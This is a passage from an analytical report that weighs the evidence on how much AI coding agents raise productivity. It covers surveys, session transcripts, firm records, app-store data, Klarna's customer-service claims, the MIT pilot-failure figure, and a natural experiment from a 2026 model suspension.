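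METR also looked closely at seven people who claimed at least a tenfold gain on two or more of the value questions. It could examine public work by two of them and was confident both had exaggerated. Two others described achievements that METR thought agents probably couldn't manage. A fifth seemed to have agents doing an impressive amount of work, but METR suspected the gain was in quantity rather than value. It couldn't judge the last two.

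One question asked respondents to value AI tools in money, and the median respondent would give up 29% of a month's salary to keep them for that month. If pay matched the value of a person's work, losing AI would reduce that value by 29%, which would mean AI makes the work 1.4 times as valuable. This matches the bottom of the range respondents had reported. The agreement is encouraging, but METR considers this evidence weak because it had a language model guess the salaries, the answers varied enormously, and nobody had to pay. An employee also wouldn't bear the full loss from going without AI, because much of the lost output would have belonged to the employer.

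Most executives in Yotzov and colleagues' survey reported no effect. This is consistent with the answers from METR's respondents, half of whom regularly used Claude Code. A threefold speedup for a few programmers could easily be too small to notice across a whole firm.

### Tasks that people do only because AI makes them cheap

Amy Deng of METR tried a method that relies less on people's impressions. She collected 5,305 transcripts of Claude Code sessions that seven of METR's technical staff ran in January 2026. A language model read a summary of each session and estimated how long an experienced engineer would have needed to produce the successful parts by hand. Deng divided this estimate by the time the person actually spent, counting every ten-minute period in which they typed at least one message. The ratio ranged from about 1.5 for one person to about 13 for another.

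Deng offers these figures as a soft upper bound on how much more productive the staff became. The model's estimates were mostly too high, though usually within a factor of two or three of 34 estimates by people. When several staff members estimated their own savings for a few days, every answer was below the calculated figure. The measure of time spent is also rough, because it leaves out time when someone only read the agent's output but counts a single short message as a full ten minutes.

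Even with perfect time estimates, the method would exaggerate productivity gains because of task substitution, in which people use AI for work they would never have done by hand. Suppose a developer uses an agent to finish eight hours of ordinary work in four. The developer spends the other four hours building a monitoring tool that nobody would have built by hand, since it would have taken 40 hours and is worth only as much as four hours of ordinary work. The day's output would have taken 48 hours without AI, so the calculated gain is sixfold. But the output is worth only 12 hours of ordinary work, so the gain in value is 1.5 times.

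This happened often in Deng's data. One staff member reviewed eight pull requests and judged that about three and a half of them were work they wouldn't have done without AI. These made up about 47% of the estimated time for all eight.

The transcripts also leave out everything people did without the agent. If someone works four times as fast with Claude Code for four hours and then spends four hours in meetings, they are only 2.5 times as productive over the whole day. People also give the agent tasks they expect it to succeed at, so its success rate in transcripts can't be applied to the tasks they kept for themselves.

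The person with the thirteenfold saving usually had more than two agents running at once, while the others averaged between one and one and a half. Running several agents may be an advantage that METR's trials didn't measure, because developers in them worked on one task at a time. But it also makes low-value work easier to take on, because an extra agent can build something optional while the developer works on the main task.

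Epoch AI applied a similar method to the public code of OpenAI's Codex. Three language models estimated how long each merged pull request by 41 core contributors would have taken by hand. In the second quarter of 2026, 8% of contributors' working days contained more than 24 hours of estimated work, compared with about 1% in the second half of 2025. If the estimates are right, AI must have done a large part of the work on those days, because no engineer could do that much by hand. But on a typical pull request the highest estimate was 2.5 times the lowest, and Epoch AI had no human estimates to check them against. Epoch AI treats the result as an upper bound on time saved, again because of task substitution.

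### Eight times as much code

AI companies often report how much code AI writes, or how much more code their staff produce with it. Anthropic reported that in the second quarter of 2026 its contributors merged eight times as much code per person per day as in 2021 to 2024. Thomas Kwa of METR tried to work out what this implies for the productivity of Anthropic's researchers.

Kwa starts with a standard economic formula, in which a researcher's output is

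Y = C^β × N^(1−β)

where C is the amount of code they produce, N is the amount of everything else (such as ideas, experiments and writing), and β is the share of their time that they spent on coding before AI. If β is one half, and AI multiplies C by eight without affecting N, output rises by the square root of eight, or 2.83 times. The choice of β matters a good deal. If coding took up only 30% of their time, the gain would be about 1.9 times.

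The formula also depends on an assumption about how well extra code can make up for a lack of other work. Kwa found that changing this assumption makes little difference, with the overall gain staying between 2.7 and 3 times. If code is of little use without more ideas and experiments, researchers will spend less time coding, so AI must make coding about 23 times faster for them to produce eight times as much code, but they will have much more time for everything else. If code is a good substitute for other work, researchers will spend most of their time coding, and AI need only make it about five times faster for the same eightfold increase. When Kwa also assumed that AI speeds up unimportant code much more than important code, the estimate fell to between 2.3 and 2.7. His central estimate is about 2.5.

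These estimates treat a line of code from 2026 as equivalent to one from 2023, which may be their weakest assumption. AI often uses more lines to do the same thing. In METR's 2025 trial, developers who completed tasks both with and without AI wrote somewhere between 1.2 and 2.6 times as many lines with it. If Anthropic's code is now 1.83 times as long for the same function, the real increase in output per person is 4.4 times rather than 8, and Kwa's estimate drops to about 2. He doubts that longer code explains much more of the increase than that. AI was already writing most of Anthropic's code in late 2025, when output per person was 2.5 times the old level, and output has since risen to 5.8 and then 8 times that level.

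Researchers may also be producing code of little value. Kwa mentions colleagues at METR who built a web page, which nobody would have written by hand, for viewing the dependencies between a project's tasks. The model partly allows for this by assuming that each additional piece of code is worth less than the last. But it also assumes that people divide their time to best advance their research, whereas some may write code with agents because it is fun.

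Nate Rush, one of the two lead researchers on the 2025 trial, agrees that a twofold gain is plausible but thinks Kwa draws too strong a conclusion from one number. Rush suggests that if AI code is 1.5 times as wordy and about half of it has very little value, the real increase is closer to 2.5 times than 8, and Kwa's argument fails. Kwa's simplest formula would then give a gain in research output of about 1.6 times. Rush also worries about whom Anthropic counts as a contributor. Anthropic could resolve much of this disagreement by publishing how its researchers divide their time and how much of the new code they still use a few months later.

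In April 2026 Anthropic said AI's effect on the pace of its research was "well short of" a doubling. This needn't contradict Kwa's estimate of how much more each researcher gets done, because the pace of research also depends on computing power. Under one rough model that Kwa cites, multiplying researchers' output by 2.83 would multiply the overall pace of progress by only 1.77.

### Google DeepMind's two accounts

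The share of code that AI writes is even harder to interpret than the total. If AI writes 80% of a company's code, total output may have grown fivefold while engineers write as much as before, or it may be unchanged while engineers write a fifth of what they used to.

Google DeepMind reported in October 2026 that AI wrote most of its production code but had not significantly accelerated its AI progress, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet*. The company's internal index of model capabilities had kept rising at a steady rate. About 88% of code changes needed a person to steer the work or contribute to it, so agents rarely worked alone.

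Koray Kavukcuoglu, one of the lab's leaders, gave a different impression in an interview published on 29 November. He called recursive self-improvement, in which AI helps to build its successors, a major factor in the lab's recent gains, according to The News International. Both accounts could be true. If each advance is harder than the last, AI might contribute a lot to every new model while the pace of progress stays the same. AI's contribution may also have grown after the period the October report covered.

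The October report is better evidence on the narrower question of whether AI had already sped up progress, because it compares the rate of improvement over time. Its finding also went against the company's interest in promoting its own tools. But a steady trend doesn't show what the rate would have been without AI, so the report can't establish how much the agents contributed.

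## What happens to output when firms deploy agents?

Unlike usage figures or impressions, a firm's records show how much work its employees finished before and after they got an agent. But they don't show how much the same employees would have finished without one. Firms rarely assign agents at random, so researchers have to construct that comparison afterwards. Three studies from 2026 did this in different ways.

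### Building a comparison without random assignment

Differences in output between people who use agents and people who don't mostly reflect differences between the people themselves. In *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review*, He, Agarwal and colleagues (2026) found that early adopters of AI tools at one company were opening nearly two standard deviations more pull requests than everyone else before they adopted the tools. Comparing the same people before and after adoption avoids this problem, but output may have risen for everybody over the same months.

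Difference-in-differences uses both comparisons at once. Suppose adopters go from 20 pull requests a month to 30, while developers who never adopt go from 10 to 12. Adopters rose by 50% and the others by 20%, so the estimated effect of the agent is 1.5 / 1.2 = 1.25, or 25% more output. It doesn't matter that adopters started at twice the level. When developers adopt in different months, researchers usually fit an equation such as

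log y = α + γ + βA + ε

where y is one developer's pull requests in one month, α is that developer's usual level, γ is whatever moved everyone's output that month, A is 1 if the developer was using AI and 0 if not, and ε is everything else. Using AI then multiplies output by e to the power β.

The method assumes parallel trends, meaning that without AI, adopters' output would have changed in the same proportion as the others' did. That assumption fails if, for example, developers tend to adopt an agent in the month they start a big new project. An event study partly checks the assumption by estimating the gap between adopters and others for each month before and after adoption. If the gap was already widening before adoption, something other than the agent was probably responsible. A steady gap before adoption supports the assumption, but it can't rule out another change that began in the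 same month as adoption.

A matched event study pairs each adopter with one non-adopter with similar earlier activity. A synthetic control combines the records of many non-adopters into a series that closely tracked the adopters before the rollout, then uses that series to estimate what the adopters would have done afterward without the agent. The estimate is valid only if nothing else that affected output happened to the adopters alone.

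All these methods also assume that the agents didn't affect the comparison group, which is doubtful inside a firm. If developers without an agent write less because they are reviewing their colleagues' extra code, the calculation counts the loss as part of the adopters' gain.

### Command-line agents at Microsoft

In early 2026 Microsoft offered its engineers two agents that run in a terminal, Claude Code and GitHub's Copilot CLI. In *Adoption and Impact of Command-Line AI Coding Agents*, Murphy-Hill, Butler and Savelieva (2026) used company records to estimate the agents' effect on output. They compared engineers who regularly merged code and used either agent in the week of 5 January with engineers who never used one. They split the non-users at random into ten groups and calculated each group's average daily merges. Using data from the previous 461 days, they fitted a statistical model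 that combined the ten series to match the adopters' merges. Over the next 115 days, adopters merged 24.0% more pull requests than the model predicted, with an interval from 14.5% to 33.7%.

The researchers tested the method by pretending that the rollout had happened on 6 October 2025, in which case it should have found no effect. The estimate was −1.1%, with an interval from −10.6% to 8.6%, so there was no sign that adopters were already pulling ahead of their colleagues in the autumn. The test can't detect a change that began in January, though, and engineers who try a new tool in the first working week of the year may also be starting new work.

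The gain was 29% in February and 20% across March and April, a difference that could be chance. Comparing the months matters because, as Murphy-Hill and colleagues point out, an earlier study of Cursor in open-source projects found that an initial jump in output had disappeared by the third month.

The researchers also compared each engineer's weeks of heavy and light agent use. Engineers merged 15% more in weeks when they used an agent on three days than in weeks when they didn't use one, and 50% more in weeks when they used one on five days or more. Heavy use may be partly a result of a productive week, since an engineer who spends the week in planning meetings has little occasion to use a coding agent and little code to merge. A firm therefore shouldn't be promised a 50% increase if everyone used agents daily. The researchers call this result an association for a similar reason.

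The 24% is more credible, but it applies to keen, active engineers who already had GitHub Copilot in their code editors. It estimates what a command-line agent added to their existing AI tools, which could be less than the gain from going from no AI to an agent. Engineers who have to be pushed into using an agent may gain less.

The least convincing result is the comparison between the two products. Engineers merged 24.9% more in weeks when they used Copilot CLI and 11.4% more in weeks when they used Claude Code. All three researchers disclose that they work for Microsoft, which owns GitHub, the maker of Copilot CLI. Nobody assigned engineers to either tool, and the researchers suggest that people may have used the two for different tasks.

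### A company told to double its output

In June 2025, the chief technology officer of a mid-sized business-software company told its engineers to double their productivity within twelve months by using AI. The company measured productivity by merged pull requests per engineer per month and paid for unlimited use of Cursor and Claude Code. A study by He and colleagues obtained the company's records, which cover 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests between January 2024 and April 2026.

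The company hit its target in the tenth month. Active developers opened an average of 44.3 pull requests in April 2026, 2.09 times the monthly average of 21.2 in early 2025. It is less clear how much of this increase AI caused. He and colleagues compared developers who used AI with those who didn't in the same month, and estimated that AI multiplied output by 1.46 at the level of use the company had reached by April. The remaining factor of 1.43 (2.09 / 1.46) was common to users and non-users. AI may have contributed to that part too, for example through automated reviewers that checked everyone's code. The researchers therefore put the total effect between about 1.5 and 2.09.

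Even the lower figure is uncertain. It combines a jump of about 12% when a developer starts using AI with a further gain of about 31% that grows with the amount of code the developer has already written with AI. The second part is partly circular, because developers who ship more code also accumulate more AI-written lines. He and his colleagues also tried two methods that compare new adopters only with people who haven't adopted yet, since earlier adopters' output may still be rising. These gave average gains of 14% and 18%, neither significant at the 5% level. The researchers argue that both figures are too low, because these methods treat the steep rise of early 2026 as a general time trend instead of an effect of AI. That may be right, but by then few developers were left for comparison, with only 36 working without AI after the last model release in the study. The study is good evidence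 that AI raised the number of pull requests, but the size of the increase is poorly supported.

The gains also depended on the age of the repository. Adopting AI raised output by about 44% in repositories created since 2022. In older ones, the estimated increase was 12%, which could be due to chance. This fits METR's first trial, where developers were slower with AI on projects about ten years old.

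Developers don't seem to have split their work into smaller pull requests, even though a target based on pull requests gave them a reason to. The median pull request grew from 35 to 61 lines, bug fixes and new features rose faster than the total, and extra working days explain at most a fifth of the gain. But agents can write wordy code, and some of the extra fixes may repair faults that other AI-written code introduced. He and colleagues say their checks don't show what the added code was worth. Spending on Claude Code also rose from $42 to $856 per developer per month between July 2025 and April 2026, and spending per pull request rose more than tenfold.

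Much of the other burden fell on reviewers. The company's pull requests rose to 3.1 times their early-2025 level while the number of reviewers rose to 1.5 times, so each reviewer had about twice as many to handle. People reviewed 68% of pull requests, down from 89%, and left written comments on 21%, down from 39%. Automated review grew from about 19% to 84%. The share that no person reviewed went from 11% of the old volume to 32% of a volume three times as large, so the number of such pull requests rose about ninefold.

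This hadn't caused visible damage by April 2026. Developers undid more merged changes than before, but these reversals grew more slowly than the number of pull requests. Developers were also no more likely to follow an AI-written change with a quick bug fix than with a new feature. These results are some evidence against a sudden collapse in quality, but they reveal little about whether the code will be hard to maintain in two years. The company measures success by counting merged pull requests, and that count would be the same either way.

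*Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) surveyed people who review AI-written pull requests. Most respondents reported a higher volume and said that low-effort submissions from newcomers added to the pressure.

### From lines of code to released software

A merged pull request still has to be released before it reaches users. In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) followed more than 100,000 developers on GitHub to see how much of the gain remains at release.

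The study matched each adopter with a developer who had been similarly active in the same week one year earlier. It used the earlier year because a developer in 2025 with no visible trace of AI might have been using it privately. The design assumes that, without AI, developers' output in 2025 would have followed the same trend as that of similar developers in 2024.

People often pick up a new tool when they are about to do a lot of work, which would make any tool look effective. To check for this bias, Demirer and colleagues applied the same method to two products without AI: GitHub Pro, a paid subscription, and Docker, which packages programs so that they run on any machine. Both produced a large spike in commits that soon faded. The researchers found no lasting effect from GitHub Pro and a lasting rise of 23% from Docker. Agents that work alongside a developer had a lasting effect of 109%,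 so the bias could explain some of that rise but not most of it. The researchers' estimate for autocomplete, 36%, is also reasonably close to the 26% from the randomized Copilot trials.

The table shows the estimated increases 21 to 30 weeks after adoption. "Supervised" agents work on the developer's machine while the developer watches, and "independent" ones take a task and return a pull request. The last column is the sum of the other three, calculated before rounding.

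| What they counted | Autocomplete | Supervised agents | Independent agents | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lines of code changed | 228% | 741% | 658% | 1,628% |
| Files changed | 51% | 187% | 52% | 290% |
| Commits | 36% | 109% | 34% | 179% |
| Pull requests | 11% | 65% | 72% | 148% |
| Projects worked on | 14% | 26% | 14% | 53% |
| Releases | 10% | 20% | not measured | 30% |

The paper's headline results (180% more commits, 50% more projects and 30% more releases) come from that last column. The 180% is the sum of estimates for different groups of developers, including those who adopted autocomplete in 2022 and those who adopted agents in 2025.

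It also averages each developer's percentage change, which gives occasional programmers as much weight as prolific ones. If one developer goes from 1 commit a week to 2 and another from 100 to 110, the average change is 55%, but together they make only 11% more commits. The weighting matters here because the least active developers gained most. With supervised agents, commits rose by 217% in the least active quarter of developers and 62% in the most active. A firm full of professional programmers should expect a gain closer to 62%.

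Some of the large fall from commits to releases comes from the units. Agents tend to write longer code, which inflates the first row. Release counts can understate output, because a project that publishes monthly can put three times as many fixes into each version without publishing more often. The release estimate also excludes most developers, because they had published nothing in the 11 weeks before adoption. It varies a lot by product, with releases rising by 29% among Claude Code adopters and hardly at all among adopters of Codex or Copilot's supervised agent.

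Demirer and colleagues then looked at whether more software was reaching the public. Between 30,000 and 50,000 new iPhone apps appeared each month from 2023 to early 2025, rising to about 100,000 by April 2026. New extensions for the Chrome browser rose from about 5,000 a month to 13,000, and a long decline in new Android apps ended. But each month's new apps didn't attract more total ratings or downloads in their first three months than earlier groups had. The share of new iPhone apps with fewer than ten ratings after three months rose from about 79% to 86%.

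So the additional apps had mostly not found users. The apps may be poor, or people may not have time for more of them, in which case even good ones wouldn't increase total use. The researchers can't tell which. Their figures also leave out software that companies write for themselves and improvements to existing apps, so they are weak evidence about what agents are worth inside a firm.

### How a bottleneck limits the gain

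Demirer and colleagues think most of the shrinkage comes from bottlenecks. A release requires code, but it also requires people to test it, review it and decide what goes in, and extra code helps little if the amount of that work stays the same. How much it helps depends on the elasticity of substitution, σ, which measures how easily one input can replace another. When σ is close to zero, the inputs have to come in nearly fixed proportions, like cars and steering wheels.

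Suppose that code and human effort have equal weight. If a team has C times as much code as before and puts in H times as much human effort, its output changes by a factor of

Y = (½C^ρ + ½H^ρ)^(1/ρ), with ρ = (σ − 1)/σ

With σ = 0.25, ρ is −3. If the team has 2.8 times as much code (the increase in commits) and its human effort stays the same, Y = (½ × 2.8⁻³ + ½)^(−1/3), or about 1.24.

| Code | Human effort | Output |
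|---|---|---|
| 2 times | unchanged | 1.21 times |
| 2.8 times | unchanged | 1.24 times |
| unlimited | unchanged | 1.26 times |
| 2.8 times | 1.5 times | 1.80 times |

Doubling the code gives the team most of the gain possible from more code, and even infinite code would add only five percentage points more. Increasing human effort by half would add far more. This illustrative example uses round numbers and equal weights, not the weights Demirer and colleagues estimated.

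The paper's own fit, based on the autocomplete results, uses the same σ but gives a weight of 0.75 to the previous stage's output and 0.25 to human effort. It applies the formula five times, once for each step from lines of code to releases. Starting from 228% more lines, it predicts 54% more files and, four steps later, 9% more releases. The measured increases were 51% and 10%. With these weights, even unlimited code would raise releases by only about 9%. Supervised agents raised them by 20%, so if the model is right, they must be helping with more than writing code.

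That assumption is very uncertain, because the model has two adjustable numbers and only five results to match, and wordy code would produce some of the same pattern. The model also holds human effort fixed, but a developer whose agent writes the code can spend that time reviewing instead. Kwa's estimates for Anthropic's researchers allowed for this kind of shift, and the elasticity made little difference to the result. The company with the doubling target found more reviewers and handed much of the checking to software, so the ceiling of 1.26 didn't apply to it. A bottleneck calculation is more useful for predicting where work will pile up next than for estimating how much a firm can ever gain.

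### Klarna and the work of 700 agents

Outside software, researchers have fewer detailed records, and much of the evidence comes from companies describing their own success. The best-known case is Klarna, a Swedish payments company. In 2024 it said that an AI assistant built on OpenAI's models was doing the work of 700 full-time customer-service agents (Fortune, 2024). The assistant handled 2.3 million chats in its first month, two-thirds of the total, and resolved them in less than two minutes on average, according to 10minhotel's *Klarna changes its AI tune and again recruits humans for customer service*. Klarna expected it to improve profit by $40 million that year.

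Klarna's phrase "the work of 700 agents" gives an estimate of equivalent staff, and the estimate is odd. If 700 people had to handle 2.3 million chats in a month, each would get about 3,300, or more than 150 per working day, which leaves about three minutes per chat. The questions may have been very simple, human agents may handle several chats at once, or Klarna may have calculated the 700 in some other way.

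A share of chats is also different from a share of the work. In May 2025 Klarna was still outsourcing customer service to "the few thousand human agents" its chief executive, Sebastian Siemiatkowski, mentioned to Bloomberg (quoted in PYMNTS's *Klarna Focuses on Human-Powered Customer Service*). If that means 3,000 people, the assistant was doing about a fifth of the work while handling two-thirds of the chats. The human agents would have handled the harder cases and anything that didn't come in by chat.

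In the same interview, Siemiatkowski said cost had been "a too predominant evaluation factor" and the result was "lower quality" (Fortune, 2025). Klarna began recruiting people again so that customers could always reach a human. EMARKETER's *Klarna backtracks AI customer service plans* called this a sharp reversal, and many people now cite Klarna as proof that AI can't do customer service.

Klarna wanted the new recruits, who would log in remotely when needed, to replace its outsourced human agents, not its AI assistant, which was still handling two-thirds of inquiries. By early 2026, Klarna estimated that the assistant was doing the work of more than 850 full-time human agents, according to Sacra's *Klarna Monetizes Premium Human Support*.

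Klarna's shrinking workforce is also poor evidence that AI is replacing workers. Finextra reports that headcount fell from 5,000 to 3,800 in a year because the company didn't fill the jobs of people who left. A hiring freeze shrinks a workforce whether or not AI takes over the vacant jobs.

The episode does undermine Siemiatkowski's statement, three months before the interview, that AI could already do all the jobs people do. It also gives reason to doubt the measures Klarna chose. A chat can be short because the assistant solved the problem or because the customer gave up. Klarna also reported 25% fewer repeat issues, but customers who gave up may not come back. Judging quality would require randomly assigning similar questions to people or the assistant and checking later whether the problems were solved.

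### The report that 95% of pilots failed

Sceptics often cite the claim that 95% of companies' AI pilots fail, which headlines attributed to MIT in August 2025. Shares in several AI-related companies fell that week, and Kahn (2025), in *An MIT report that 95% of AI pilots fail spooked investors*, names the report as one of the supposed reasons.

*The GenAI Divide* (Challapally, Pease and colleagues, 2025), a report from Project NANDA, which began at the MIT Media Lab, draws on a review of more than 300 publicly announced AI projects, interviews with people at 52 organisations and a survey of 153 senior leaders at four conferences. Challapally and colleagues call their findings preliminary, and the report covers generative AI in general rather than agents specifically. Its key passage, quoted in Redmond Channel Partner's *MIT Finds Only 1 in 20 AI Investments Translate into ROI* (2025), reported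 that 5% of integrated pilots were "extracting millions in value" while most had "no measurable P&L [profit and loss] impact".

An AI tool can be useful without measurably affecting profit. Kevin Werbach, a professor at the Wharton business school, tried to trace the 95% figure and found only a narrower claim, that organisations had successfully implemented 5% of custom AI tools, where success meant a "marked and sustained" effect on productivity or profit (quoted in Raynovich, 2025, *Why We Don't Believe MIT NANDA's Weird AI Study*). By that definition, a tool that saves one department a few hours a week counts as a failure.

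The base of the 5% figure is also unclear. According to the summary in Rossman Partners' *State of AI Report by MIT*, 60% of organisations evaluated a specialised tool, 20% ran a pilot and 5% put one into production. If all three are shares of the same organisations, a quarter of those that ran a pilot succeeded, and the 95% consists mostly of organisations that never ran one. For general tools such as ChatGPT, more than 80% ran pilots and about 40% deployed them, or roughly half of those that ran pilots. BigDATAwire says the MIT report also found that tools developed with outside partners reached deployment about 67% of the time, compared with 33% for tools that companies built themselves. A writer could therefore take a success rate of 5%, 25%, 50% or 67% from the same report, depending on which tools and organisations are counted.

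Kahn notes that Project NANDA develops technical standards for networks of AI agents, so it might benefit if companies concluded that their current tools don't work. Kahn saw no sign that this had skewed the results. The bigger problem is that Challapally and colleagues didn't explain how they arrived at the number.

Raynovich's alternative is no better. It collects more than 130 case studies in which companies reported clear benefits from AI. Nestlé, for example, believes that an internal version of ChatGPT cut the time it takes to develop new ideas from six months to six weeks. Raynovich admits that the collection favours successes, but still concludes that a 95% failure rate is impossible. The case studies don't rule out that rate, because if 2,600 companies had tried AI and 95% had failed, there would still be 130 successes to collect.

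Vendors' case studies are also skewed towards successes, because vendors pick their happiest customers and neither side has much reason to publish a failed project. Even an honest case study usually compares the result with the company's previous way of working, so the measured effect of the AI includes the effect of any reorganisation that came with it. A collection of case studies can show which uses are worth trying, but not how often they work.

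Few of the executives surveyed by Yotzov and colleagues had seen any effect on productivity. This is much better evidence that gains were still rare at the level of whole firms, but it doesn't show that the firms' pilots had failed.

### The people behind deployed agents

Descriptions of agents in use also tend to leave out how much work people do for the agents. For *Measuring Agents in Production*, Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues (2025) interviewed 20 teams that build agents and surveyed 306 practitioners between April and November 2025. Of the practitioners surveyed, 86 were working on systems already in production or in a pilot with real users. The systems came from 26 fields, including finance, technology and health care.

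Most of these agents had limited autonomy. In 68% of the systems the agent took at most ten steps before a person intervened, and in 47% it took fewer than five. Of the 31 practitioners who answered a question about evaluation, 74% relied on people to check the output. Sixteen of the 20 teams interviewed had laid out the sequence of tasks in advance instead of letting the agent plan its own.

One of these agents prepares requests for insurers to approve a patient's treatment. It always looks up the patient's coverage, then reviews whether the treatment is medically necessary, then identifies risks. Another helps engineers deal with failures in running systems, but it can only read those systems and write a report, and an engineer decides what to do. A firm could truthfully advertise that the first agent automates insurance approvals and the second responds to incidents, but a reader might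 well imagine that nobody else was involved.

Any estimate of what an agent saves should subtract the time people spend helping it, just as it should subtract the time a maintainer spends checking a patch. Few teams seem to have calculated this carefully. Although 80% of the practitioners said they had built their agent to raise productivity, only 39% compared it with the software or people that did the work before, and 26% said there was no meaningful baseline. Among those who had looked at alternatives, 83% preferred the agent, but they were judging their own product.

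Pan and colleagues found respondents mainly through professional networks and events linked to the University of California, Berkeley, and they counted only agents that had reached at least the pilot stage. Their study therefore can't show how often projects fail before the pilot stage, and they warn against reading its percentages as the true shares among all agents. Teams also told them that they deliberately restricted agents to keep them reliable, so a limit of ten steps doesn't mean that the agent would have failed at the eleventh.

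Agents can now work for much longer, and some of these limits have probably loosened. But Google DeepMind still needed people to help with most code changes in October 2026, even though it has good reason to let its agents work alone where they can.

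## Do higher benchmark scores lead to more finished work?

Announcements of new coding models usually include a higher benchmark score, but a customer can't tell from the score how much more work the model will get done. Comparing its users with those of other models doesn't settle the question, because early adopters may be better programmers or may save their hardest tasks for the newest model. On seven days in July and August 2026, for example, developers merged 91.7% of public pull requests that named Claude Opus 4.8 and 89.2% of those that named Claude Fable 5, although Fable 5 had the higher benchmark scores. In *Higher-Scoring Coding Models Did Not Get More Work Done*, Hua (2026) found that most of this gap disappeared in comparisons of pull requests from the same developer and project.

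A better test would be to take the stronger model away from people at a time they didn't choose and see whether their work suffered. The US government did this by accident in June 2026.

### Nineteen days without Fable 5

Anthropic released Fable 5 on 9 June. Three days later the Commerce Department ordered the company to stop all foreign nationals from using it, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026). The order followed a report of a way to bypass the model's safeguards. Anthropic couldn't check its users' nationality, so it shut off the model for everyone until 1 July (Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5*, 2026). Its other models stayed available.

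Most Fable 5 users in Hua's data moved to Opus 4.8. Anthropic had reported SWE-Bench Pro scores of 80.0% for Fable 5 and 69.2% for Opus 4.8, a gap of 10.8 points. The benchmark has only 731 public tasks, so the true gap could be from about 6 to 15 points.

Claude Code can add a line to a pull request that names the model. Hua used these lines to compare 297 developers who named Fable 5 during its first three days with 8,908 who named Opus 4.8 but never Fable 5. The main outcome was the share of pull requests merged within seven days, and Hua used difference-in-differences to compare how it changed in the two groups.

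The suspension changed which model people used. Among the 297 developers' pull requests that credited Claude as a co-author, 82% named Fable 5 during the model's first three days, 0.9% during the suspension and 27% in the two weeks after it returned. The merge rate was only 1.4 percentage points higher when Fable 5 was available, with an interval from 1.4 points lower to 4.3 points higher.

Hua checked the method by comparing the two weeks before the release with the suspension. Nobody had Fable 5 in either period, so the comparison should show no difference. The estimate was −2.6 points, with an interval from −6.2 to +1.1. The interval is compatible with no difference, but the estimate is larger in size than the effect the study was trying to measure.

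Hua also followed 1,208 developers who switched to a newer Claude model around the time of five releases between April and September 2026. They opened 15,442 pull requests in the weeks just before and after. The newer models scored 5 to 18 points higher on SWE-Bench Pro, yet the developers' merge rate changed by −0.9 points, with an interval from −1.9 to +0.2. The developers chose to switch, so this is weaker evidence of cause and effect than the suspension provides, but the estimate is much more precise.

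### Little room to improve

Before Fable 5 came out, its future users already merged about 93% of their pull requests within a week. During the suspension they merged about 92%, so even a perfect model could have raised the rate by only about eight points. An increase of 4.3 points, the top of Hua's interval, would have meant merging about half of the remaining pull requests within a week.

Developers also didn't use Fable 5 for everything when they had it. Hua allowed for this and estimated a gain of 2.7 points for each pull request that used the model, with an interval from −2.6 to +8.0. At the top of that interval, almost every pull request would have been merged. The suspension alone therefore can't rule out either that the model made no difference or that it fixed nearly every failure.

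The upgrades give better evidence on this. Developers who switched to newer models had merged 95% of their pull requests the week before, so their merge rate could rise by at most five percentage points. After subtracting the change among developers who didn't switch, Hua's interval runs from −3.1 to +0.9 points, so the newer models helped developers merge at most about a fifth of the work that would otherwise have gone unmerged. But some of that work may have gone unmerged for reasons no model could fix, such as a developer changing plans.

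A merge was also weaker evidence of quality in this study than it is in a project with strict reviewers. In a sample of 2,019 pull requests, 95% were merged by their own authors, and 90% had no approval from anyone else. Half of all merges came within half an hour. A merge therefore shows that the developer considered the work finished, but not that a maintainer would have accepted it. Fable 5 could have written code that reviewers would have liked better without changing the merge rate.

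The sample is also unusual. Only about 1% of the merged Claude Code pull requests that Hua checked named the model in their description, where a large search can find it. The 297 developers each opened about five pull requests a day, about two thirds of them in their own repositories. A company where colleagues review every change might get different results.

Hua partly addresses the problem that some pull requests don't name a model. Those that did had similar merge rates to other Claude Code pull requests. When Hua repeated the suspension analysis on all 76,907 pull requests by the 297 developers, whether or not they credited Claude, the estimated effect was +0.5 points, with an interval from −2.3 to +3.3. However, only 14% of these pull requests named Fable 5 in its first three days, and only 2% did after its return, so the estimate could be close to zero even if the model had a large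 effect. Weighting each developer equally in the same data produced a gain of 3.6 points, which was barely statistically significant. None of Hua's many other alternative calculations found a clear benefit from Fable 5.

### Other outcomes also stayed flat

Hua's main reply to the objection about room to improve is that other measures had plenty of room and didn't improve either. The table shows what happened after the upgrades. The last two rows are relative to developers who didn't switch, and the weekly count includes a sixth upgrade.

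| Outcome | Usual level | Change with the newer model | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Merged within seven days | 95% | −0.9 points | −1.9 to +0.2 |
| Merged within an hour | 78% | 0.0 points | −1.9 to +1.8 |
| At least one failed automated check | 19% | +0.3 points | −1.4 to +2.0 |
| Merged within seven days, for developers who had unmerged work before | not reported | −1.3 points | −6.9 to +4.3 |
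| Pull requests merged per week | no upper limit | +2.4% | −4.9% to +10.2% |

The result for automated checks is the most persuasive, because a program decides whether a check passes and about a fifth of pull requests had a failure. If the newer models made fewer mistakes on this work, failures should have become rarer. The comparison isn't perfect. A check can fail for reasons unrelated to the model's code, and developers sometimes submit unfinished work to see what the checks find.

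The weekly count is the measure closest to the subject of the paper's title, but its interval is wide. The data rule out a dramatic jump in merged work in the week after an upgrade, but they don't establish that developers got no more done. A 10% gain from a single upgrade is still consistent with the data and would be very valuable to a software company.

### Three readings of the result

Hua thinks the results were flat mainly because developers mostly gave agents tasks the older model could already do. Hua cites an Anthropic survey of 132 of its own engineers and researchers, who mostly delegated work that was easy to check. More than half said they could fully hand off no more than a fifth of their work. Developers also didn't seem to attempt harder tasks after the upgrades, because the length of their descriptions, the number of files they mentioned and the share of new features stayed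 about the same.

Evidence from harder work supports this explanation. On the Remote Labor Index, human graders accepted almost twice as many freelance projects from Fable 5 as from Opus 4.8, though Fable 5 had a larger budget. Opus 4.8 failed more than 90% of the projects, which left a lot of room for a better model to improve on its results. A model can be much better at difficult work without making a visible difference to routine bug fixes.

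Merges may also be too coarse a measure. A developer who needs one attempt with the new model and three with the old one merges one pull request either way. The public record doesn't show the time saved, or whether the developer had to rewrite much of the code first. Hua accepts that measuring time saved would require a randomized trial. The data on task size are too noisy to help. When the same developers used both models, their pull requests with Fable 5 changed about 16% more lines, but the interval runs from 9% fewer to 48% more.

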